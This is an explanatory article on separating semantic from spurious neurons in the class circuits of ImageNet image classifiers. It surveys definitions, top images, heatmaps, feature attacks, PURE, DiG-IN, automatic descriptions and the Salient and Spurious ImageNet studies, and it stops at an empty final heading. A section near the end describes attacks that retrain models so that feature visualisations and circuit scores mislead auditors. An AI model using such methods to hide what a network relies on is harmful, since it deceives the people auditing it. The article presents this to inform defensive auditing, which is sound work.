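# Telling semantic neurons from spurious ones in the class circuits of image classifiers

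## Neurons, class circuits and spurious cues

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on how these networks reach their answers uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with roughly 1,300 training images each. The network is trained only on the photographs and their labels, which don't mark where the object is. If birds stand near the crocodile in enough of the photographs labelled "African crocodile", the network can learn to use birds as evidence for that label, along with scales and teeth. Researchers call such a cue spurious. They want to know which internal parts of a given classifier respond to the object in a given class and which respond to its usual surroundings.

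### Neurons and circuits

Most of these studies examine classifiers that are convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer before it. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, with one number for each position, and a high number means that the filter's pattern is present there. Here, "neuron" means a whole channel rather than a single cell of the grid. A neuron's activation measures how strongly its pattern is present in the image.

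ResNet-101, a standard network of 101 layers, has four large blocks. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, count as neurons the channels at the output of each block: 256 after the first, 512 after the second, 1,024 after the third and 2,048 after the fourth, which makes 3,840 in all. After the fourth block the network averages each channel over its grid, so that every one of the last 2,048 neurons comes down to a single number, and it then computes a score for each class:

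$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the averaged activation of neuron $j$ on image $x$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that neuron for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A neuron in the last block contributes $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ to the score of class $k$. Neurons in earlier blocks affect the score through all the layers after them, so researchers have to estimate their contribution by other means. All 1,000 classes use the same 2,048 final neurons, but each class has its own weights.

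To find the neurons behind a class, researchers use a set of images, usually all of that class, called the concept dataset. Anani and colleagues take 50 photographs per class from ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from the training images. A selection method runs the network on the concept dataset and assigns each of the 3,840 neurons a one or a zero. The neurons assigned a one make up the class circuit.

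A class circuit is meant to show where in the network a class is recognized. A circuit for crocodiles, for example, can be tested directly by setting the activation of every neuron outside it to zero and checking whether the network still labels crocodiles correctly. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour, and an engineer who wants to debug or edit the behaviour has fewer neurons to inspect.

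But sufficiency doesn't establish what the neurons in a circuit respond to. For the class "African crocodile", Anani and colleagues show one neuron that responds to teeth and another that responds to birds. Either can raise the crocodile score on photographs that contain its pattern, and a circuit containing both may pass the zeroing test, so another method is needed to tell them apart.

### Two definitions of "spurious"

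Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it is likely to co-occur with the object but is not part of it. Fingers, for instance, are spurious for the class "band aid". They label neurons the same way, according to the features the neurons respond to. Anani and colleagues call core neurons "semantic". A semantic neuron for a class responds to a part or property of the object itself, while a spurious neuron responds to something that tends to appear with the object.

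Singla and Feizi first told the crowd workers who labelled features that a spurious feature is one that could be removed without changing the label. The workers then marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", since a dog is still recognisable when its limbs are out of the picture. Because this was the wrong answer, Singla and Feizi changed the definition to depend on whether a feature is "part of the object", even if it isn't needed to recognise the object.

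Singla and Feizi also give a more formal version with three variables: the label L, the core features C and the spurious features S. L and S are independent given C, so $P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$. For example, once the core features of a crocodile are known, a bird beside it adds no information about the label. They call this version incomplete because there may be other confounding factors in practice.

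*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines spurious features partly by how the classifier uses them. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with an object of that class but also appears in some images without one. It becomes spurious when the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. A spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when no such object is present.

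Their main example is the hummingbird feeder. About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Four ImageNet classifiers label photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". Two of these photographs have bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still label them "hummingbird" although ImageNet also has a "bee" class.

Harm can also arise when two classes share a feature. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats. These errors lower accuracy on the fountain class, which an ordinary test can detect. But relying on feeders to recognize hummingbirds may not lower test accuracy, because a test set may contain no feeders without hummingbirds.

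Taken strictly, the condition on the two sets doesn't separate the teeth neuron from the bird neuron, because plenty of photographs show teeth, like birds, without a crocodile. To exclude teeth, we also need the idea that a spurious feature accompanies the class object but is not part of it, which Neuhaus and colleagues use too and which matches Singla and Feizi's definition. The two accounts work best together. A neuron is semantic if its feature is part of the object and spurious otherwise, and a spurious feature is harmful if it suffices for the class prediction without the object. The crocodile example doesn't establish that the model would classify a photograph of a bird alone as a crocodile, since ImageNet has many bird classes that would compete for it, so the bird neuron is spurious but quite possibly not harmful.

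### The same neuron under different classes

A neuron that responds to birds is semantic for the class "house finch", since house finches are birds. It is not unusual for a neuron to be semantic for one class and spurious for another. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) reports a neuron, apparently for mountains, that is core for the classes mountains, valley and volcano and spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot. In the network examined in *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), a neuron that responds to flowers is core for daisy and spurious for monarch butterfly. This happens partly because the networks have few final neurons per class. Neuhaus and colleagues observe that ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101 that also has 2,048 final neurons, has only about two for each of the 1,000 classes, so some end up core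 for one class and spurious for another.

"Spurious" therefore describes a relation between a neuron and a class, so calling a neuron spurious requires naming the class. Wang and colleagues complain that most benchmarks for spurious features use one list of spurious attributes for all classes, though water is spurious for an otter and not for a lakeshore. Deleting the bird neuron from the network to fix the crocodile class would also remove it from the finch classes. An engineer can avoid this by changing only the neuron's weight for the crocodile class or, if the aim is only to describe the network, by removing the neuron from the crocodile circuit. A complete labelling of ResNet-101 would need a label for each of its 3.84 million pairs of neuron and class.

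### Hidden parts and useful context

The definitions are hard to apply in two kinds of case. In the first, part of the object isn't visible in the photograph. A crocodile's teeth are hidden when its mouth is shut, and its legs are hidden when they are under water. A semantic neuron can therefore be inactive on many images of its own class, while a spurious neuron is active on most of them if the background hardly varies. How often a neuron is active on the concept dataset therefore doesn't indicate whether it is semantic or spurious.

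In extreme cases, the whole object is missing. ImageNet's test images are usually cropped before they reach the network, and Neuhaus and colleagues note that for classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the cropped image often doesn't show the object. A classifier that gets these images right does so from the surroundings, and these correct answers raise its accuracy score. Because the core features are unknown in these images, the formal definition helps little here. It says only that the surroundings are uninformative once the core features are known.

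The second kind of case is context that a sensible observer would use. Singla and colleagues give the example of a lit match. The flame is not part of the matchstick and may be bright enough to hide it, but a small flame of that shape is good evidence that a matchstick is there. They want a training method to leave such evidence usable when the core features are absent. Neuhaus and colleagues also accept that people use context to become more confident in a decision, and they do not treat every spurious feature as a defect. Their category of harmful features covers a bird feeder that makes the classifier predict a bird when none is visible, but not one that only helps it decide about a small, blurred bird. These effects differ by degree, however, and a single neuron may have both on different photographs.

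### Why an auditor needs the distinction

A spurious neuron does no damage as long as the background stays as it was in training. Wang and colleagues measured what happens when the background changes, using the 357 of 1,000 ImageNet classes for which they had found spurious cues. Within each class they ranked the images by how strongly the cues were present, and compared the accuracy of 89 models at the two ends of the ranking. Every model did worse overall where the cues were weak or missing, as with otters on land. For some classes the models did worse when the cue was present, because it was tied more closely to another class and pulled the answer towards that class. The accuracy gaps for individual classes were highly correlated across the models, and Wang and colleagues infer from this that the training data matter far more than the way a model is trained. If they are right, a newer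 design trained on the same photographs will probably have much the same weaknesses.

In medicine, the background can change when a model is used at a new hospital. Singla and colleagues cite a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token that the hospital places on the scan. The network did poorly on scans from new hospitals. Further testing at the original hospitals would probably not have exposed the problem, because the token remained a good predictor there. An auditor who saw that the network used a neuron for metal tokens would have been warned before any new hospital installed it.

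Class circuits could give this kind of warning, but an unexpected neuron in a circuit doesn't always indicate a fault in the classifier. Suppose an auditor finds a bird neuron in the crocodile circuit. The classifier may rely on birds to recognise crocodiles, which is a fault the audit should report. Or several of the 50 photographs may happen to contain birds, in which case the circuit is a poor description of how the network recognises crocodiles in general. Removing the neuron from the circuit corrects the description but doesn't change the classifier. Anani and colleagues caution that people could mistake a circuit that has passed their test for a complete account of the model's behaviour, when it captures only a subset of the underlying computation.

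They test whether a neuron's selection is stable, meaning that the neuron stays in the circuit, or stays out of it, when a few images are added to, removed from or replaced in the concept dataset. This definition refers to the images and the selection method but not to visual features such as teeth or birds, so evidence is needed to show that the stable neurons are also the semantic ones.

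## Finding out what a neuron responds to

To check whether a stable neuron is also semantic, a researcher has to find out which pattern makes it fire. The activation is only a number, but several tools turn it into something a person can look at or read. Each tool can mislead in a different way.

### The most activating images

The simplest method is to run the network on a collection of photographs, pick out the few that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. Singla and Feizi use five images per neuron, drawn only from those the network assigns to the class in question. For the crocodile class, for example, the viewer sees what activates the neuron in crocodile photographs, which may differ from what activates it in other classes.

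Five photographs of crocodiles may also share water, mud and birds, so they don't show whether the neuron responds to the crocodiles or to something else they have in common. The choice of image collection also affects which patterns people can recognise. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, examined a neuron in the last layer before the class scores of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-101. The ImageNet images that activate it most let them recognise some of the patterns it responds to, but not spiders.

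Top images also can't rule out a description that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The overlap in the last column is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

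| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three activating pictures can use only the first column of numbers, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". To reject "animal", they would also need to see the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron. Similarly, if the crocodile images that most activate a neuron all show birds, it may respond only to white birds, or only to birds standing in water.

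### Heatmaps

A heatmap shows which region of an image activates a neuron by colouring the image red where the activation is high. The values come from the neuron's grid of activations, enlarged to the size of the image. Singla and Feizi show a neuron whose images contain ground, water and sky. The heatmap covers the ground, so the viewer can rule out water and sky.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses a related technique to crop each top image to the part that matters for the neuron. One neuron in the paper responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of the uncropped photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats, which could easily distract a viewer.

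The grid is coarse, however. For an image of the usual size, the last block of ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 produces only 7 by 7 cells, and each cell depends on a large part of the image. In one of Singla and Feizi's photographs, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, so it does not show whether the neuron responds to the cougar, which would make it semantic for "cougar", or to the wires, which would make it spurious.

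A heatmap also shows where a neuron responds, but not which property of that location it responds to. If the heatmap covers a crocodile's back, the neuron may respond to the scales, the colour or the outline. Some cues have no location. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps and optimised images may be unable to display.

### Images optimised to raise the activation

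For the cougar photograph, Singla and Feizi use a third tool, the feature attack. It starts from the photograph and computes, for every pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the neuron's activation. It changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps and repeats the calculation on the new image:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x \phi_j(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\phi_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Each step strengthens the pattern that the neuron responds to. In the cougar photograph, the result shows that the neuron responds to the wires, so it is spurious for "cougar". Other researchers start from random noise instead of a photograph and call the method feature visualisation.

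This works badly on most classifiers. A standard network is highly sensitive to tiny changes spread over many pixels, so the optimisation can greatly raise the activation while a person sees only noise or no difference. Adversarial training removes much of this sensitivity. During training, an algorithm alters each photograph, within a fixed limit on the total change, to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. To raise a neuron's activation in such a network, the optimisation has to make larger changes, which tend to form patterns that a person can recognise. Singla and Feizi use an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for this reason.

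Adversarially trained networks give clearer pictures, but they are less accurate on ordinary photographs, and practitioners more often deploy standard networks. The neurons of the two networks also don't correspond by number, so a clear picture of neuron 500 in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 doesn't show what neuron 500 responds to in a standard one.

If a neuron responds to several patterns, the optimised image may blend them into something that resembles none of them. Ju and colleagues try to separate the patterns by optimising for one class at a time. They maximise $\phi_j(x) + \gamma f_k(x)$, where $f_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. They also use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to keep the image close to a description of the class. But this objective also rewards parts of the class object that the neuron ignores, so a viewer could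 mistake a spurious neuron for a semantic one. Ju and colleagues therefore mask the regions where the neuron's activation is low.

Optimised images may not help people much in practice. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page describes two large experiments with human participants, in which feature visualisation conveyed no more information than simple baselines. Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (ICML 2026) that both top images and optimised images rely on rules of thumb. They propose instead to model how a neuron's activation shifts the distribution of natural images.

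### Counterfactuals for a single neuron

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) also uses optimisation, but instead of changing pixels freely, it adjusts the random noise and text that the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a realistic image. With the settings used in the paper, the same noise and text always give the same image, so one can calculate how each input affects the neuron's activation. The resulting images stay close to what a photograph could show.

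For a neuron counterfactual, they first find inputs that reproduce a real photograph $\hat{x}$. They then raise or lower the neuron's activation and penalise any change to the object. In simplified form, the new image $x$ maximises

$$\pm\,\phi_j(x) - w\,\lVert S \odot (x - \hat{x})\rVert_2^2$$

where $S$ is a mask that is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The plus sign raises the neuron and the minus sign lowers it. The background can change freely.

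They applied this to neurons that crowd workers had labelled spurious. For the class "fiddler crab", raising the neuron's activation adds sand to the photograph and lowering it removes the sand. For "prairie chicken", the same procedure adds and removes dry grass. The animals hardly change, but the classifier's confidence in the class changes greatly. The feature attack reached higher activations on the same photographs, but it added mostly artificial patterns and mostly lowered the confidence in the class, so a viewer could easily conclude that the neuron counts against the class.

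Augustin and colleagues take the shifts in confidence as a strong sign that sand and dry grass are harmful spurious features, meaning that they are enough to produce the class prediction without the animal. However, the crab stays in every version of its photograph, so these images show only that the sand affects the confidence. A separate experiment supports the stronger claim for another class, "great white shark". Augustin and colleagues took photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and increased a feature that Neuhaus and colleagues had found for that class. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier predicted "great white shark" although neither image contained any part of a shark. That feature was a weighted combination of neurons, so the result doesn't transfer directly to single neurons.

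Even a clean counterfactual changes the activation of more than one neuron. New sand in an image affects every neuron that responds to sand, beaches or pale colours, and the shift in the classifier's confidence is the sum of these effects. The tool therefore gives good evidence of what the neuron responds to, but weaker evidence of how much the classifier depends on it.

The generated images can also show fine differences between neurons. In another ImageNet classifier, Augustin and colleagues found four neurons that all respond to water. Each fires strongly on one kind of water and only weakly on the images generated for the other three. They started each search with a text prompt naming the objects that a vision-language model listed in the neuron's top training images. The search may therefore miss patterns that are absent from those images, and it can't show patterns that Stable Diffusion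 is unable to draw.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues found one neuron in ResNet-50 that fires on printed letters and on orcas, and another that fires on badgers and on the ketchup and mustard in hot dogs. They also looked at how clearly the images that activate each neuron most strongly fall into two groups. For a few hundred of the 2,048 final neurons, the separation was large enough to suggest polysemanticity.

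A neuron that responds to two patterns, such as orcas and printed letters, can be hard to label as semantic or spurious. In a photograph of an orca, it usually fires on the animal, which makes it semantic for the class "killer whale". If another photograph of the class has a printed caption, the neuron may fire on the letters, which are not part of the whale. Looking only at images of one class often avoids this problem, because the second pattern may never occur in them. If both patterns do occur, the neuron is semantic on some photographs and spurious on others, but a class circuit has to include or exclude it as a whole.

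PURE splits the neuron instead. Dreyer and colleagues assume that each pattern reaches the neuron through its own set of neurons in the layer below. For each of the 100 most activating images, they calculate how much every lower neuron $i$ contributes to neuron $k$:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

$A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations of the two neurons, and the derivative measures how much a small change in $A_i$ would change $A_k$. Each image gets a list of contributions. Dreyer and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to group images with similar lists, and they treat each group as a "virtual neuron" with its own circuit. Unlike a class circuit, this kind of circuit leads to a single neuron. They calculate a new image's list and assign the image to the nearest group.

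Dreyer and colleagues split a neuron that responds to dogs and mazes into two virtual neurons. One group of images contained shaggy dogs and the other contained mazes, so a researcher could label each virtual neuron separately. They also compared their method, PURE, with clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer, which reflect everything in the photograph, including objects that the neuron ignores. PURE separated the images better in three sizes of ResNet and for every number of groups from two to five.

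This comparison used CLIP to measure how similar the cropped images in each group were, but CLIP can group images differently from the network. One ResNet-50 neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP puts windmills and dogs in separate groups, as if the neuron were polysemantic, though the network may use it for one pattern. The number of groups is also a choice, and two are too few for a neuron that responds to three patterns.

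### Automatic text descriptions

Inspecting thousands of neurons by eye takes a lot of time, so researchers have written programs that describe each neuron in words. Some choose a phrase from a fixed list by comparing the neuron's activations with the images that fit each phrase. Others give the images that activate the neuron most, or captions of them, to a language model. One of these, MAIA, can also generate and edit images to test possible descriptions.

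*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested five such programs on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and another 100 from ViT-B-16, a classifier with a different design. For each description, the study estimated the correlation, over all of ImageNet's validation images, between the neuron's activation and whether the image fit the description. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation. Having three raters label every image would have cost about $600 per description, so the study sampled 90 images for each, favouring those most informative about the correlation, and corrected the result for the uneven sampling. Two crowd workers marked which of the 90 images fit the description. Checking all 1,000 descriptions cost $720.

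The correlations were low. Linear Explanations, which picks the phrase that best predicts the activation over its whole range, averaged 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match phrases to neurons, averaged 0.16. The other three, including both programs based on language models, averaged about 0.12. A correlation of 0.19 means that the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation (0.19 squared).

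The measured correlation somewhat understates how well the descriptions fit. In a pilot with clear concepts such as "lizard", the workers' answers were wrong about 13% of the time, and such errors lower the correlation. A yes-or-no description also can't match every gradation of an activation. In addition, the study allowed each program only one concept per neuron. In a separate automatic test on ResNet-50, the score of one version of Linear Explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could combine about four concepts, as one would expect if many neurons respond to more than one thing. Even allowing for these limitations, a single phrase leaves out most of what these neurons do.

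Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the language models did no better than simpler programs. The models' descriptions focus on the images that activate a neuron most and are too specific for images that activate it less, and the quality of the descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. Earlier studies could easily have missed the first fault, because most asked people only whether a description fits the top images.

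The paper with the pet example tested that measure along with 17 others. It took descriptions that fit their neurons well and made them too broad by marking random extra images as fitting, until about twice as many images counted. A sound measure should give the broadened description a lower score. The share of top images that fit the description did not fall for any of the neurons. Only five of the 18 measures, including correlation, reliably detected both descriptions that were too broad and ones that were too narrow. A description such as "bird" can therefore score high on top images alone even if the neuron ignores most birds.

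### Changing the pictures by altering the model

The tools described so far mislead by accident, but a model's owner can also make them mislead on purpose. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) slightly retrained existing classifiers to change what their neurons seem to respond to without changing the classifiers' answers. Their method, ProxPulse, changed both the top images and the optimised images while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

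*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives more detail for AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier. Nanfack and colleagues picked two target photographs and raised the activation of every neuron in a layer on images close to these. Afterwards, most neurons in the layer had the same top images and nearly the same optimised image, so it was no longer possible to tell the neurons apart by these images. In the fifth layer, each neuron's ranking of images stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 between before and after. The top images are such a small part of what a neuron responds to that they can change completely while the rest mostly stays the same. In the fourth layer, the rank correlation was −0.28, so the neurons themselves had probably changed as well.

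The team then examined circuits that lead to a single neuron. In their AlexNet example, ProxPulse left in place at least half of the circuit's neurons in each earlier layer. They therefore built a second attack, CircuitBreaker, to change the scores that determine which connections belong to such a circuit. Nanfack and colleagues report that the correlation between the old and new scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6, while the neuron at the end of the circuit kept its function. The attack worked less well when it targeted several circuits at once. The team didn't test class circuits, but these also depend on scores for how much each part contributes, so similar attacks on them are plausible.

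Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, also change the optimised images without altering the network's architecture or much reducing its performance. Their method changes how the network behaves on inputs far from ordinary photographs, which the optimisation passes through but normal use never reaches. These attacks matter to an auditor who receives a model from someone with a reason to hide a spurious cue. Such an auditor would do well to compare a neuron's activations on many ordinary photographs, including those that activate it weakly. The attacks are not evidence that ordinary training produces deceptive pictures.

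### From the pattern to the label

Suppose the model has not been altered to mislead the tools, and the tools agree that a neuron responds to sand. Calling the neuron spurious for the class "fiddler crab" still requires knowing that sand is not part of a crab. Neither the training labels nor the pictures of the neuron contain that fact, so whoever interprets the pictures has to supply it.

Deciding whether a neuron's pattern belongs to the object takes no effort when the pattern is sand. For a neuron that responds to triangular shapes, knowing the pattern isn't enough, because the triangle in a photograph of a dog may be an ear or the roof of a kennel behind it. The viewer has to go back to the images of the class, find where the neuron fires and decide whether that place is part of the object.

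## Deciding whether a feature belongs to the object

Two research groups have had people judge whether features belong to the object for a large part of ImageNet. Singla and Feizi released the Salient ImageNet dataset in 2021. Neuhaus and colleagues followed with Spurious ImageNet in 2022 and revised their paper in 2023. Both groups collected labels and then tested how much classifiers depend on the labelled features. They disagree about what people should label and which test reveals a harmful cue.

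### Five neurons per class, five votes per neuron

Singla and Feizi could not ask people to inspect all 2,048 final neurons of their adversarially trained ResNet-50 for every class. They ranked the neurons by their average contribution to the class score:

$$I_{k,j} = w_{kj}\,\bar{\phi}_j^{(k)}$$

Here $\bar{\phi}_j^{(k)}$ is the mean activation of neuron $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $k$, and $w_{kj}$ is the neuron's weight for that class. Earlier work looked for neurons whose activation correlates with the network's mistakes. That approach misses a cue that helps the network classify every image correctly, such as water behind every duck.

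Crowd workers judged the five highest-ranking neurons for each of 232 classes, mostly classes on which networks did unusually well or badly. For each neuron, they saw the top images, heatmaps and feature attacks beside a description of the class. They then chose whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A neuron counted as spurious if at least three of its five workers chose a separate object or the background.

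The workers called 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious, and these belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, so a longer list would probably have contained more of them.

The labels depend mainly on the heatmaps. In the reasons workers had to give, "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, appeared more than 1,200 times, while "amplified", which referred to the feature attacks, appeared 29 times. The instructions encouraged this by telling workers to use the feature attack only when a heatmap covered several objects.

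A label based on five images may not hold for the rest of the class. To check, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images in the class that most activated each spurious neuron, about 5% of the class. A second group of workers compared heatmaps for the five of these images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers saw the same feature in both sets.

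Singla and colleagues extended the labels to all 1,000 classes in 2022, bringing the total to 4,370 semantic and 630 spurious neurons, counted once per class. When they repeated the check on the 260 most activating images, it succeeded for 96% of the semantic neurons but only 87% of the spurious ones, so labels for spurious neurons are less dependable on images that activate the neuron less strongly.

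### Adding noise to one region

The workers' labels don't show whether a classifier needs the feature. To measure that, Singla and Feizi enlarged the neuron's grid of activations into a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, and added random noise $z$ to the photograph where the mask was high:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

They set the strength $\sigma$ to 0.25, which leaves the content recognisable to a person. Painting the region black instead might lower the network's accuracy just because the ordinary photographs it was trained on contain no black patches.

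This test used a standard ResNet-50 rather than the adversarially trained network the neurons came from. The result is therefore about what a region of the photograph shows, such as water, and not about any one neuron in the standard network.

The standard network recognises the class "drake", the male duck, with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Each figure comes from 65 photographs, so the network classified at least 27 fewer photographs correctly with noise on a spurious region, and at most three fewer with noise on a core region.

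In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on some spurious region caused a drop at least 20 points larger than noise on some core region did. This criterion is lenient because one such pair is enough to meet it, and the network may still depend heavily on another part of the object.

The same cue can also matter a great deal for one class and very little for another. One neuron, which probably responds to water, was spurious for three animals. Adding noise to its region caused a drop of 27.7 points for "hippopotamus", 4.6 for "black swan" and 3.1 for "red-breasted merganser".

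Across all classes, Singla and Feizi found that four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. They inferred that these networks don't distinguish between the two. In a follow-up, they and their colleagues found faults in this comparison. The two accuracies came from different sets of images, and the masks for spurious features often covered much of the object. A network that withstands every kind of noise will also show only a small difference, whatever features it uses.

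Singla and colleagues therefore used one set of images for both measurements. They enlarged the core mask to cover more of the object and treated everything outside it as spurious. They also divided the difference in accuracy by the largest difference possible for a network with the same average:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_{\text{out}} - a_{\text{on}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}$$

Here $a_{\text{out}}$ is the accuracy with noise outside the object, $a_{\text{on}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar{a}$ is their average. A high relative core sensitivity (RCS) means that the network relies mostly on the object. For example, accuracies of 95% and 85% give an RCS of 0.5, while 60% and 50% give only 0.11, although the gap is ten points in both cases.

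Among 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, averaged 0.23. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. This complicates the results of both labelling studies, because each took its features from an adversarially trained network, which may rely on surroundings more than standard networks do.

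### Directions in place of single neurons

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for features that vary within a class, such as a hummingbird feeder, which is absent from most photographs of hummingbirds. The neurons with the highest average contribution tend to be active on most images of the class, and none of the top five for "hummingbird" in Singla and Feizi's network revealed the feeder.

Their method starts from the contributions of all 2,048 final neurons to the class score. For each training image $x$ of class $k$, it forms the list $\psi_k(x)$, whose entry for neuron $j$ is $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$, and subtracts the class average $\bar{\psi}_k$. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these lists differ most from image to image. It finds a second direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction $v_l$ is a weighted combination of neurons, and its contribution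 to the class score is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle v_l,\ \psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k \big\rangle$$

The class score is exactly the sum of the contributions of all the directions and a constant. For "hummingbird", the second direction picks out photographs with a visible feeder, and the third picks out photographs with part of a feeder.

For each class, the group took the 128 directions with the most variation. For each direction, they started from a plain grey image and optimised it to raise that direction's contribution. They kept the ten directions whose images gave the highest probability for the class, which favours features that can trigger the class by themselves.

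A machine-learning researcher then looked at the optimised image, five training images and the heatmaps for each direction. The researcher marked a direction as spurious only if the optimised image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and the researcher marked 337 directions as spurious. A second person reviewed these and removed 15, which left 322 in 233 classes.

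A direction for feeders doesn't show which individual neurons in a class circuit respond to them. The method also misses any background that raises the score equally on every image of the class, because the effect becomes part of the constant. Singla and Feizi's average would rank the neuron for such a background highly. Their method therefore tends to find backgrounds that hardly vary, while directions tend to find objects that appear in only some of the photographs.

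### Photographs of the cue without the object

To test whether a feature is harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that show the cue but not the object. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the contribution $\alpha_l$ and searched the highest-ranked ones. For "freight car" they found graffiti on other surfaces, and for "koala" they found eucalyptus and other plants. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and many of the top photographs for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead, so they added photographs of feeders from Flickr.

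Spurious ImageNet contains 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the cue without the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to give it the class label. Because the photographs were chosen partly for misleading classifiers, the dataset can't be used to measure how often ordinary photographs of a cue, such as a feeder, mislead them.

In a smaller experiment, the group collected ten photographs for each of three cues without consulting any classifier. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled six of the ten feeder photographs "hummingbird", eight of the ten canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the ten American flag photographs "flagpole".

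Classifiers are compared on the full dataset by AUC (area under the curve). Here, AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a class a higher probability on a random test photograph of that class than on a random photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that always ranks the real object higher scores 1, and one that can't separate the two scores 0.5. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for several models. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

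| Classifier | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

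More accurate models usually score better, but this ResNet-101 is more accurate than the ResNet-50 and much worse at separating objects from their spurious cues. It has the same design as the network in which Anani and colleagues look for class circuits. Training on ImageNet-21k helps, probably because that dataset has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. The group also proposed a correction, SpuFix, that raised the scores without retraining.

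Some classes scored much worse than the average. For "Band Aid", the adversarially trained network scored 0.246, so it usually gave the cue a higher probability than a real plaster.

A high score can be misleading too, because AUC compares only the order of the probabilities. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both datasets scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". For "puck", every photograph of the cue received the label "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues believe the network never learned what a puck looks like, because pucks are so small in the training images.

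### Where the two studies conflict

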